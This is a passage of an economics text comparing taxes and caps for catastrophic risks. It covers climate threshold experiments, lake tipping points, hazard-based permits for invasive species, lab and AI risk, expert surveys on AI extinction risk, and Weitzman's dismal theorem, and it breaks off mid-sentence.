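So far we have assumed that a single government imposes the cap. Countries facing a common danger have no government above them, so they must agree on a total and then keep to it voluntarily. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether a threshold helps them do so. They had 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, play a game in forty groups of ten. The students did not know that the game represented climate negotiations.

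Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. The first 10 cost €0.10 each and the other 10 cost €1 each. Each member received €0.05 for every chip the group contributed, but if the group contributed too few, every member lost a much larger sum. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but they didn't have to keep their pledges.

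Some groups knew they needed 150 chips. Others knew only that the required number was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. The experimenters also varied whether the groups knew the size of the loss.

| Chips needed | Loss per student | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
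| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

With a known threshold, 18 of 20 groups succeeded, and in each of the two failures a single student contributed far less than promised. With an unknown threshold, all 20 groups failed. Sixteen contributed too little to have any chance, and the other four had at most a 20% chance and lost the random draw. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

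The students' incentives explain the contrast. Suppose they know the group needs 150 chips, and nine of them have contributed 15 each. If the tenth contributes 10 instead of 15, she saves €5 but loses €15, so she has good reason to contribute her share. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range cuts the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to her because she would lose €15 in a disaster. With the €0.05 payment, a chip that costs her €1 is worth €0.20 to her. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so everyone would be better off if they all contributed their full 20 chips, but each student does better by leaving it to the others.

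Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* argues that when the benefit of avoiding a threshold is high enough, the threat of catastrophe in effect enforces a treaty, because any country that breaks it brings disaster on itself. Uncertainty about the threshold removes that enforcement. Averaged over the places the threshold might be, expected damage rises only gradually for each country, as it does for a regulator, so each country has little reason to hold back.

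A little uncertainty about the threshold need not prevent cooperation. With the payoffs above, if the threshold is known to within a range of about 15 chips, each €1 chip cuts the chance of a €15 loss by nearly seven percentage points, so it is worth buying out of self-interest. In a follow-up experiment, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg compared groups on either side of such a dividing line and found that behaviour was highly sensitive to which side they were on. Even an uncertain threshold seems to help, since groups facing one cooperate more than groups facing none, according to the review of earlier experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

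These experiments have little bearing on a government that caps its own firms, because it can fine any firm that exceeds its permits. They are not evidence for a price between countries either, since each country would have a similar incentive to charge its firms too little. The stakes were also small, and the students could not punish one another, as countries sometimes can. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Such penalties give countries a reason to cooperate even when nobody knows the threshold.

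### When society is already past the threshold

A threshold also causes problems for a regulator when pollution has already passed it. Once pollution has killed all the fish in a river, the marginal damage from more pollution is low, even though total damage is high.

Suppose firms' marginal gain is 30 − 2q when they produce q units in total, and the disaster does 100 of harm for as long as the total stays above 12. Above that level, each extra unit adds only 1 of harm. A tax of 1 leads firms to produce 14.5 units, where marginal gain and marginal damage both equal 1, so it is the right tax by the usual rule. If the regulator tries a small cut to 14 units, firms lose 0.75 and harm falls by only 0.5. But with a cut to 12, firms would lose 8.75 and harm would fall by 102.5.

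Economists call this problem nonconvexity. *Externalities and Fundamental Nonconvexities* (Murty 2006) credits William Baumol and David Bradford with showing in 1972 that it can arise when the harm to others is large enough. Several totals may then each be better than slightly higher or lower ones, although only one is best overall. A tax equal to marginal damage can keep society at one of the others. Baumol and Oates explain in *Detrimental externalities and nonconvexities in the production set* that taxes influence which of these outcomes an economy reaches but cannot remove the nonconvexity.

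According to Murty, Boyd and Conley argue that the problem disappears once a model includes the limit on how much waste land, water and air can absorb, and lets people trade that capacity. She replies that the problem remains for pollutants such as greenhouse gases, where firms keep adding to the existing stock.

A cap can fail in the same way, although nonconvexity is sometimes treated as a reason to prefer caps. If the regulator adjusts the cap by comparing the permit price with marginal damage, she will leave it at 14.5, where both equal 1. In this example, either a cap of 12 or a tax of 6 would restore the better outcome. To choose either, she has to compare the two outcomes as a whole, so she needs to know roughly where the threshold is and how much harm crossing it causes.

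In other cases, returning to the old total does not undo the damage. *The Economics of Shallow Lakes* (Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw, 2000) studies lakes that receive phosphorus from farms and sewage. Too much phosphorus feeds algae, which cloud the water and kill the lake-bed plants that help keep it clear. In the paper's model, the best steady inflow for a clean lake is 0.1 (in scaled units), and the lake turns murky if the inflow reaches 0.1021. Cutting the inflow back to 0.1 does not clear the water. It must first fall to 0.0898 and can then return to 0.1.

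A cap of 0.1 is therefore right for a clean lake but keeps a murky one murky. The case for a cap is strong before the lake flips, because an inflow just over 2% above the best level is enough to flip it, and firms facing a tax could easily exceed that level by as much. After a flip, the regulator has to tighten the policy well beyond its old level and relax it only once the lake has recovered. A constant tax may not be enough. Mäler and colleagues find that it leads to the best long-run outcome if few communities share the lake, but not necessarily if many do.

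In some lakes, phosphorus leaves the water so slowly that no cap or tax on the inflow can reverse the first flip. The only remedy then is to change the lake itself, for example by introducing certain kinds of fish.

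## In what unit can a catastrophic risk be traded?

Sulphur dioxide is measured in tons, so a permit for it is easy to define. For a catastrophe that has never happened, a government could issue permits in three units: the probability of the catastrophe, the activity that could cause it, or that activity multiplied by a risk weight.

Activity is the easiest unit to count. A regulator of virus research could require one permit per experiment. But suppose a routine experiment has a 1 in 1 million chance of starting a pandemic, and an experiment that makes a virus more contagious has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If a laboratory doing routine work sells ten permits to one doing the riskier experiments, the number of experiments stays the same, but the chance of a pandemic rises by about 1 percentage point.

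A risk weight corrects for this by requiring more permits for the more dangerous activity. With a weight of 1 for the routine experiment and 1,000 for the dangerous one, the second laboratory would have to buy 1,000 permits for each experiment. A government could weight the computing power used for AI in the same way. This assumes that someone can measure the weights, which is far from certain.

Permits for probability look more direct, because probability is what the government wants to limit. The trouble is that probabilities do not add up.

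### From probability to hazard

If ten independent sources each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, the chance that none of them does is 0.99^10, or 90.4%. The chance of a catastrophe is therefore 9.6%, slightly less than the sum of 10%. With two sources at 30% each, the chance of no catastrophe is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so the chance of a catastrophe is 51%, well below the sum of 60%. The sum is too high because it double-counts the 9% of cases in which both sources would cause a catastrophe.

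This gap lets firms raise the total risk while obeying the cap. Suppose the government issues 60 permits, each for one percentage point of probability, and two firms hold 30 each. The total risk is 51%. If one firm sells its permits to the other and shuts down, the total risk can rise to 60%.

The remedy is to trade hazard, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that no catastrophe occurs. A source with probability p of causing a catastrophe has a hazard of

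h = −ln(1 − p).

The chance of escaping catastrophe from several independent sources is the product of the chances of escaping each one. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so hazards add exactly. A source with a 30% probability of causing a catastrophe has a hazard of −ln(0.7) = 0.357. Two such sources have a combined hazard of 0.713, which converts back to a probability of 1 − e^(−0.713) = 51%. If two firms each held a permit for one source's hazard and one bought the other's whole permit, the buyer could raise its own probability from 30% to at most 51%, and the total would stay at 51%.

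Hazards also add across years. If a government accepts at most a 1% chance of catastrophe over ten years, it can allow a total hazard of 0.01005, or about 0.001 a year, and divide that among firms however it likes.

The conversion barely matters for small risks. A 1% probability is a hazard of 0.01005, and for a 1 in 100,000 risk the two numbers match to five significant figures. The conversion becomes important when a few sources are each very dangerous, or when many small risks add up to a large total.

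### Permits for invading species

Economists have worked out such a proposal for shipping. Ocean-going ships take on and discharge ballast water to stay stable, and the water carries organisms between ports. People have introduced at least 145 alien species into the North American Great Lakes since the 1830s, and ballast water has been the main route in recent decades. Horan and Lupi (2005), in *Tradeable risk permits to prevent future introductions of invasive alien species*, asked whether permits could limit this risk more cheaply than rules that specify what ships must do.

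A regulator cannot tell which ship released a species, and most ships never release one, so the permits must rest on an estimate of each ship's risk. In *Economic Incentives for Controlling Trade-Related Biological Invasions in the Great Lakes*, a companion study of subsidies for the same ships, Horan and Lupi multiply a ship's ballast capacity by a base rate of invasion, then reduce the result according to whether the ship filters its water, heats it or exchanges it at sea. This estimate is an activity multiplied by a risk weight, although they express it as a probability.

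They then simulated 315 ships and three species that biologists considered likely invaders. They assumed that, without controls, each species had a 10% chance of invading in any year, or 65% over a decade. Cutting the annual chance to 5% with a uniform payment for each reduction in a ship's estimated risk cost 28% more than the cheapest possible set of measures. Doing so with a payment for filters cost 56% more than the cheapest set, and with a payment for exchanging ballast at sea, more than twice as much.

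The advantage of targeting estimated risk almost disappeared under a stricter limit of 0.5% a year. Nearly every ship then needed filters, so paying for filters cost only 11% more than the cheapest option, compared with 6% for paying by risk. Horan and Lupi call the simulation a numerical example because biologists knew so little about the species. But its general lesson, that weighting by risk is most useful when firms have several ways to reduce it, is plausible.

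Feng and Hennessy (2008) replied to the permit proposal in *Least-Cost Tradeable Risk Permit Scheme for Controlling Risk*. They argued that the traded quantity should be linear in the logarithm of each ship's probability of causing no invasion, which amounts to trading hazard. One more unit of hazard has the same effect whichever ship it comes from, so a single permit price works for all ships. This isn't true of probability, because one more point of probability from a ship adds to the total only if no other ship has already caused the invasion, and the chance of that differs slightly from ship to ship.

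The correction is right, but it would change little on the Great Lakes. If 315 ships together create a 10% risk, the average ship's share is about 0.03%, and at that size probability and hazard are almost identical. The correction would matter much more in a market with three or four very dangerous participants.

A small annual risk adds up over time, whichever unit is traded. Horan and Lupi note that a 1% chance each year becomes 10% over a decade and 18% over two. Any annual cap above zero only delays the expected date of an invasion, so a government has to decide how much the delay is worth.

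### Hazard favours a price, unless activity makes it climb

Choosing hazard as the unit also affects Weitzman's comparison between a price and a cap. Let H be the total hazard, and suppose the catastrophe causes a fixed loss L and can happen only once, so a second cause adds no further loss. Horan and Lupi treat invasions this way because an established species does little further damage by arriving again.

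1. The chance of the catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so the expected harm is L(1 − e^(−H)).
2. One more small unit of hazard adds harm at the rate L × e^(−H). This is the loss multiplied by the chance that nothing else causes it.
3. That rate falls as H grows. Its slope is −L × e^(−H), which is always negative.
4. This slope is the d in Weitzman's formula, s²(b − d)/(2b²), so a negative value gives the price a larger advantage than flat marginal damage would.

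This is why a price suited the 100 independent projects in the earlier example, and it would suit any fixed loss if a government could charge for hazard itself. A price would still do better than a cap if the catastrophe could recur at a steady rate with the same loss each time, because marginal damage would be flat.

Governments usually regulate activity, however, and hazard may climb faster than activity does. Let q be the amount of activity, H′ the hazard added by one more unit of it, and H″ the rate at which H′ rises. Marginal damage is now L × e^(−H) × H′, and its slope is

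d = L × e^(−H) × (H″ − (H′)²).

Marginal damage rises with activity only if H″, the curvature of hazard as a function of activity, is greater than (H′)². Only H″ could therefore favour a cap.

Two hypothetical technologies can each cause a loss of 1,000. Every unit of activity with the first adds 0.01 to the hazard. The second has a total hazard of q²/1,000 at q units of activity, so each unit adds more than the one before. Both reach a hazard of 0.1 at 10 units.

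| Units of activity | Marginal damage, constant hazard per unit | Marginal damage, rising hazard per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 18.1 |
| 20 | 8.2 | 26.8 |
| 30 | 7.4 | 24.4 |

At 10 units, d is −0.09 for the technology with constant hazard per unit and 1.45 for the one with rising hazard. If b is 2 and s² is 4, as in the earlier market, a price beats a cap by about 1.05 with constant hazard but by only 0.28 with rising hazard. If b is 1, the price beats the cap by 2.2 with constant hazard, but the cap beats the price by 0.9 with rising hazard. The extreme case of rising hazard is a threshold, a level of activity at which hazard jumps.

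Marginal damage falls again in the last row of the table because, by 30 units, the catastrophe is already very likely (59%). As with the river whose fish are already dead, the trap is that extra danger makes less difference once the risk is this high.

Hazard can also rise more slowly as trade with a region accumulates. *Policy and Risk Processes of Trade-Related Biological Invasions* (Springborn, Costello and McAusland, 2008) found support for this pattern in the number of species introduced from some regions. Perhaps the species that travel easily arrive first. For such regions H″ is negative, which favours a price even more. Moving a shipment from an old trading partner to a new one can then increase the hazard without changing the amount of trade.

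If a firm's hazard per unit rises with its own scale, a charge on hazard rather than activity makes the firm pay for the increase. A firm that doubles from 10 units to 20 under the second technology raises its hazard from 0.1 to 0.4 and pays four times as much. The case for capping activity is stronger when the government can count only activity, or when one firm's expansion makes other firms more dangerous.

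### When hazards interact

Hazards add exactly only if the sources are independent. Suppose ten laboratories use the same air filter. There is a 10% chance that the filter's design is flawed, in which case each laboratory has a 10% chance of releasing a virus this year. If the design is sound, none of them will. Each laboratory therefore has a 1% risk. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one release would be 9.6%, but it is 6.5% because the releases tend to happen together.

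Suppose one of the ten sells its permit and closes, and the buyer opens a laboratory with a different filter and an unrelated 1% risk. The hazard on paper stays the same, but the chance of a release rises to 7.1%. The closed laboratory had added little to the total, since it would fail only when the others were likely to fail too. The old arrangement was not necessarily better, though, because several simultaneous releases could overwhelm hospitals that would have coped with one, and the loss would then no longer be fixed.

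A race between developers is more worrying, because it can push the total hazard above the sum of the developers' separate hazards. Suppose two AI companies hold permits for 12 units of activity, of which the leader uses 8 and its rival uses 4. While the leader is comfortably ahead, both companies test their systems thoroughly, and each unit carries a hazard of 0.01. The total hazard is then 0.12, which means an 11.3% chance of catastrophe.

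The leader then sells 2 permits to its rival, which leaves them level at 6 units each. Both start to skip tests, and the hazard per unit rises to 0.015. The total hazard rises to 0.18, a probability of 16.5%, although the amount of activity hasn't changed. Neither company paid for the increase, because each permit covered a unit of activity, whatever its hazard, and the price reflected only what a unit was worth to each of them.

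Permits in hazard would catch this if the regulator updated each company's hazard as soon as the race began. The companies would then need permits for a hazard of 0.18 and would have to cut back. But each company's expansion would still raise the number of permits the other needed, and neither would have a reason to take the other's added cost into account.

Ballast water raises the same issue. Horan and Lupi assume that one ship's chance of starting an invasion does not depend on what other ships release. They consider this realistic for a fast-growing species that can establish itself from a few individuals, but accept that it may not hold for a species that needs many arrivals. With such a species, each ship's release would make the other ships' releases more likely to start an invasion.

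Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, divide up an AI system's risk without claiming that its parts are independent. They define the risk as expected harm and treat it as approximately the sum of shares from the system's data, hardware and models, with any interactions included in those shares. This may be good enough for one organisation dividing its own risk budget, but it would be a poor basis for trading, since a firm that sold one share would not necessarily remove the interactions included in it.

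### Harms of different size

A unit of hazard counts the same however bad the catastrophe would be. Suppose an accident at laboratory X would kill 1,000 people, an accident at laboratory Y would kill 100,000, and each has a 1% chance. Expected deaths are 10 at X and 1,000 at Y. If Y buys X's permit and doubles its risk, total expected deaths rise from 1,010 to about 2,000.

The better unit here is expected harm, the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. If the two accidents would harm different people, their combined expected harm is exactly the sum of their separate expected harms, even if the accidents are not independent. This no longer holds when the losses overlap, as they must if either accident could destroy everything.

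Such trades occurred in the US sulphur dioxide programme. *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2017) compares actual emissions in 2002 with a hypothetical case in which every plant emitted only what its own permits allowed, including any it had saved from earlier years. Total emissions were 10.2 million tons in both cases, but trading increased the harm to health by about $2.1 billion (in 1995 dollars), or 1.8%, including some 386 more deaths.

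The reason was geography. Most low-sulphur coal comes from the western states, so western plants could cut emissions cheaply and sell their permits. Transporting that coal to plants further east was expensive, so those plants bought permits instead. More people live near or downwind of the eastern plants, so the firms with the highest control costs also did the most damage per ton. One-for-one trading moved emissions towards them.

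Trading looks better when compared with a uniform limit on the emission rate. Chan and colleagues simulated such a limit for 761 older coal-fired units, keeping the units' total emissions the same. Trading cost about $200 million less than the limit and did $170 million less harm. But the 761 units emitted about 2 million tons more than their permits for the year allowed, and they covered two thirds of the excess by buying permits from other plants. The simulation leaves out the effect of moving those emissions. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing the $2.1 billion with the $200 million, because the two figures cover different plants.

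The same pattern could arise with dangerous research. If the experiments that could cause the worst accidents are also the most valuable, or the hardest to make safer, their sponsors will outbid everyone else for permits.

### Trading ratios

A trading ratio sets how many permits one source must surrender per unit, relative to another source. In the first example, laboratory B was in a crowded city, and each of its units did twice as much harm as one of A's. Suppose B now needs two permits per unit and A needs one, with 18 permits in all.

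| | 6 units each, no trading | One-for-one trading | B needs two permits per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's units | 6 | 4 | 4.9 |
| B's units | 6 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Harm | 18 | 20 | 18 |
| Cost of the cuts | 32 | 24 | 30.9 |

The ratio keeps harm at 18 but gives up most of the saving from trade. It costs 6.9 more than one-for-one trading and prevents 2 units of harm, so the ratio is better if preventing a unit of harm is worth more than about 3.4. A tax can do the same by charging B twice A's rate per unit.

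For sulphur dioxide, the damage differs between places by far more than two to one. In an article for the Cato Institute, the economists Nicholas Muller and Robert Mendelsohn estimated that emissions in large eastern cities do 50 times as much damage as the same emissions in the rural West. In *Efficient Pollution Regulation* (2009), they put the gain from damage-based trading ratios in the sulphur programme at between $310 million and $940 million a year. Henry, Muller and Mendelsohn (2011), in *The social cost of trading*, doubted that one-for-one trading was clearly more efficient than comparable conventional regulation.

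To set a ratio, the regulator must know how sources compare in the hazard a unit adds and in the size of the resulting loss. These relative values can be easier to find than absolute ones. When Chan and colleagues changed their assumptions about how deadly the pollution was and how to value a life, their estimate of total harm ranged from $46 billion to $190 billion, but the share of it that trading added stayed between 1.4% and 1.8%. A regulator might likewise be confident that one type of experiment is 100 times as dangerous as another without knowing how dangerous either is. She would still need absolute values to choose the total.

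The right ratio can also change as firms trade. Fraas and Lutter (2012), in *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, a reply to Muller and Mendelsohn, point out that estimates for nitrogen oxides imply negative marginal damage in many urban counties, meaning that more emissions there would reduce total harm because of how the gases react in the air. Ratios based on such estimates could lead to trades that increase emissions. Fraas and Lutter conclude that estimates for individual sources are not ready to be used in regulation. In the race between two developers, the correct weight also depended on how the permits were divided, so a ratio calculated before the trade would have been wrong after it.

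Uncertainty about a weight can justify lowering it as well as raising it. Hennessy and Feng (2008), in *When Should Uncertain Nonpoint Emissions Be Penalized in a Trading Program?*, work out when a unit of uncertain emissions should require more permits than a certain one. If the loss is total and fixed, the uncertain unit can require fewer. For example, a source whose hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 0.6 has a 22.6% chance of causing the catastrophe, while a source with a known hazard of 0.3 has a 25.9% chance. The regulator should average the probabilities and then convert the average back to a hazard, which gives 0.256.

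Errors in the weights do not cancel out, because firms respond to them. If the regulator gives an activity half the weight it deserves, firms pay half as much as they should for the risk it creates. Firms will move towards that activity, and each unit of hazard that another firm gives up elsewhere will allow two units there. A tax with the same errors also attracts firms to that activity.

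## What if people cannot agree how large the danger is?

Suppose a regulator values the harm from a catastrophe at $1,000 trillion, and a developer proposes a project that might cause it. One group of experts puts the probability at 1 in a million and another at 1 in 100. The right fee equals the expected harm, which is $1 billion on the low estimate and $10 trillion on the high one. No developer could pay $10 trillion, so the higher fee would amount to a ban.

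The regulator could instead set a risk budget, the total probability of catastrophe she will allow over a stated period. A budget of 1 in 1,000 allows 1,000 such projects on the low estimate. On the high estimate it allows none, because the risk from a single project is ten times the budget. Both groups might vote for the budget, but they would still disagree about how many permits to issue.

A risk budget postpones the dispute over how to value the harm. The regulator needs only each project's probability of causing a catastrophe to work out how many projects the budget allows, but she also needs a value for the harm to set a fee. She still needs that value to judge whether 1 in 1,000 is a sensible budget.

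Some disagreements make no difference to the decision. Suppose a project is worth $50 billion before counting the risk, and a catastrophe would cause $1 quadrillion in damage. The project is worth allowing only if the probability of catastrophe is below 1 in 20,000. Experts who put it at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would set fees of $1 trillion and $10 trillion, but they would agree that the project should not go ahead. The regulator only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 1 in 20,000.

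The regulator could average their estimates, but the result depends on the method. An ordinary average with equal weights gives a probability of about 1 in 200 and a fee of $5 trillion. The geometric mean, which is halfway between the estimates in powers of ten, gives 1 in 10,000 and a fee of $100 billion. Expected harm depends on the ordinary average, which a high estimate can dominate even with little weight. If she gives the high estimate only 1% of the weight, the fee is still $101 billion, about a hundred times the fee on the low estimate alone. The risk budget would then allow ten projects, assuming they all carry the same unknown risk.

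Disagreement about how large the harm is can make either a price or a cap unworkable if the estimates are far enough apart, but it is not by itself a reason to prefer one over the other.

### How far apart are the experts?

Estimates of the danger from AI are very far apart. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely future progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

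AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the same general question. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. Between the two surveys, a fee proportional to the median would have doubled, while one proportional to the mean would have risen by 13%.

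These figures come from a self-selected group. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. Estimates can vary greatly depending on who answers. When the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the question, their mean estimate was 50.5%.

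The survey question would be hard to turn into a fee because it has no deadline, covers outcomes other than extinction, and concerns all future AI progress rather than any particular project. Other surveys define catastrophe so differently that their percentages are not comparable. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years for 18 of 24 types of AI risk. Their examples of catastrophic harm were more than 1 million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. A 10% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $10 billion, while a 10% chance of losing $1,000 trillion is an expected loss of $100 trillion.

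The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at the AI company Anthropic, publicly put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Other experts doubt that such numbers mean much. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be possible to prove or disprove. Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also trained as a microbiologist, stressed that many steps would have to go right to build a deadly virus.

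Asking AI systems doesn't settle the disagreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the AI Impacts question. The middle 90% of their estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than researchers' estimates. But the models probably learned from the same published surveys, so their agreement adds little evidence.

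Agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe would not settle the policy, because people also disagree about what AI is worth and how bad a catastrophe would be. In the December 2024 survey, 34% of researchers preferred faster AI development over the next five years, 34% slower, and 29% the current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

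### What is it worth to reduce the risk?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) tried to answer this without putting any value on future generations. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country produces per person in a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

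How much to spend also depends on whether spending works. In Jones's model, AI carries a one-off risk of extinction. Without spending, the risk is δ₀, and spending x reduces it to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove, and α measures how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In his main case, δ₀ is 1% over the next decade, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. He then finds the level of spending at which another dollar would be worth as much spent on consumption today as on safety.

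| Case | Best annual spending, % of output |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's output removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3 |
| Future people also count, as many as are alive today | 29.5 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with initial risks between 0% and 2% and a wide range of other assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations. In 33% it was zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. It would also be zero in the main case if the initial risk were 0.1%. An expert at the low end of the AI Impacts survey could therefore accept the model and still reject any spending, even though the median researcher's estimate is ten times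 Jones's 1%.

When people disagree about the size of the risk, a spending programme is somewhat easier to agree on than a fee, provided both sides think the risk is large enough to justify spending at all. If the initial risk rises fourfold, from 0.5% to 2%, the best amount to spend rises less than threefold, because each further dollar removes less risk. A fee on each unit of risk-creating activity would rise fourfold if each unit's contribution to the danger did too.

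Jones assumes that companies will develop AI and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. His model does not determine how much AI a government should allow or what fee to charge. He ends by raising the possibility of a tax on AI chips to fund safety research, but does not calculate its rate.

His value for a life does help estimate the size of the loss. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. The $1,000 trillion in the fee example is only about $120,000 for each person in the world, so it may be far too low for extinction. But the $10 million figure is based on what people pay to avoid small risks. It is a reasonable guide for a project with a 1 in 1 million chance of disaster, but not for what people would pay to avoid certain death, since few have $10 million.

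Leaving future generations out of the calculation makes it more useful to a government whose voters disagree about them. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. By contrast, they think a democratic government cannot base its policy on a common argument for longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the distant future, because that argument would require extreme sacrifices from present people.

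### When the expected loss has no limit

Calculating an expected loss by multiplying probabilities by losses assumes that the total is finite. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman showed that it might not be, a result he called the "dismal theorem". Whether the total is finite depends on how quickly worse outcomes become less likely and how much worse they are for the people living through them.

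Economists often assume that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer people are. In one common version of this assumption, well-being is −1/c, where c is the share of today's consumption that people still have. Well-being is then −10 if consumption falls to a tenth of today's level and −100 if it falls to a hundredth. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below c is c/1,000, so that a fall below a tenth has a 1 in 10,000 chance and a fall below a hundredth has a 1 in 100,000 chance.

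Each further tenfold fall in consumption is then ten times less likely but ten times worse. Outcomes between a tenth and a hundredth therefore add as much to the expected loss as outcomes between a hundredth and a thousandth. There are infinitely many such ranges, so the expected loss is infinite. If each further tenfold fall were instead a hundred times less likely, each range would add less than the one before, and the total would be finite.

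A distribution is fat-tailed if probability falls only slowly as outcomes get more extreme. Weitzman argued that ignorance can create a fat tail even when the underlying process has none. Suppose future growth follows a normal distribution, under which extreme outcomes quickly become very unlikely, but nobody knows how spread out it is. A few observations cannot rule out a very wide spread. Averaging over the possible spreads gives a distribution with much fatter tails. In Weitzman's model, each more extreme range of outcomes adds more to the expected loss than the one before, so the worst outcomes dominate the total.

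To get a finite answer, someone has to decide how bad the worst outcome can be. In the example above, if consumption can fall no lower than a thousandth of today's level, there are three ranges to count. If it can fall to a millionth, there are six, and the expected loss doubles. Weitzman used a limit related to the value of a statistical life. In his model the later ranges add the most, so the answer is far more sensitive to the limit than it is in the example.

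Nordhaus replied, most fully in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and well-being falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. He thought the second assumption implausible, because it means people would pay almost anything to avoid the tiniest chance of losing all consumption. People do not behave that way towards asteroids, for example. He also argued that governments could learn about a climate disaster as it developed and act to prevent the worst.

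His point about preferences applies to any catastrophe, but his point about learning is weaker for a sudden one. A government can respond to decades of warming, but it might have only days to respond to an engineered virus that had already spread.

Taken literally, an infinite expected loss makes it impossible to set a price. The fee would be infinite for any project that made the tail even slightly fatter, and the best cap would be zero. If the project also reduced some other danger with a fat tail, the expected losses on both sides would be infinite and could not be compared. A cap avoids this problem only if the government sets the total on some basis other than expected loss.

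Even where the theorem's conditions hold, a government should not necessarily spend everything on prevention. Weitzman calculated the value of one more guaranteed unit of consumption in every possible future, including those in which people have almost nothing. A safety rule instead changes the probabilities of those futures. The right fee depends on how much one more project changes those probabilities, which the shape of the tail alone does not determine.

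If Nordhaus is right, the regulator can multiply probabilities by losses as usual. But she should publish the worst loss she assumed and show how a different one would change the fee. In the original example, raising the assumed loss from $1,000 trillion to $10,000 trillion would raise both fees tenfold, so the choice of worst loss could matter as much as the choice of expert.

### Judging by the worst case

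So far the regulator has been able to weight rival estimates. Under severe uncertainty, her knowledge does not justify any single probability distribution. She might know that a cost lies between two values, for example, but have no reason to think one part of the range more likely than another. *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty* (Hill, 2024) compares carbon taxes with permits for a regulator in this position.

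He uses a cautious decision rule called maxmin expected utility. The regulator considers every probability distribution she cannot rule out and calculates each policy's expected total cost under each distribution, counting both the remaining harm and the firms' control costs. She then chooses the policy whose highest expected cost is lowest.

The earlier market, where marginal damage is 0.5q, shows why this favours a cap. Suppose the regulator now knows only that the marginal gain from a unit is at most 30 − 2q. If the gain equals that maximum, unregulated firms produce 15 units. The regulator does not know how steeply the gain falls from the first unit to the last, so the early units may be worth far less than the maximum.

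With a cap of 12, firms give up three units worth at most 9 in total, and the other 12 units cause 36 of harm, so the total loss is at most 45. A tax of 6 leads to the same loss of 45 if the gain is at its maximum. But if the first 12 units are each worth just under 6, firms shut down under the tax. They lose units worth about 81 in total, while society avoids only the 36 of harm that would have remained under the cap.

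| Policy | Cost if the gain is at its maximum | Cost if the gain is flat, just below the tax | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 12 | 45 | At most 45 | 45 |
| Tax of 6 | 45 | 81 | 81 |
| Tax of 3.33 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 47.2 |

A lower tax reduces the danger of a shutdown, but firms will then produce too much if the gain is at its maximum. A tax of 3.33 balances these two risks and has the lowest worst-case cost of any tax, but that cost is still 2.2 higher than the cap's.

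Hill proves a general version of this. If the regulator knows only bounds on control costs and on how steeply they rise, the best cap is never worse than the best tax by this rule. Let d be the slope of marginal damage, b the slope of marginal control cost in the costliest case, and m the smallest slope she can't rule out. The best cap is strictly better if some doubt remains about how firms would respond to the tax and

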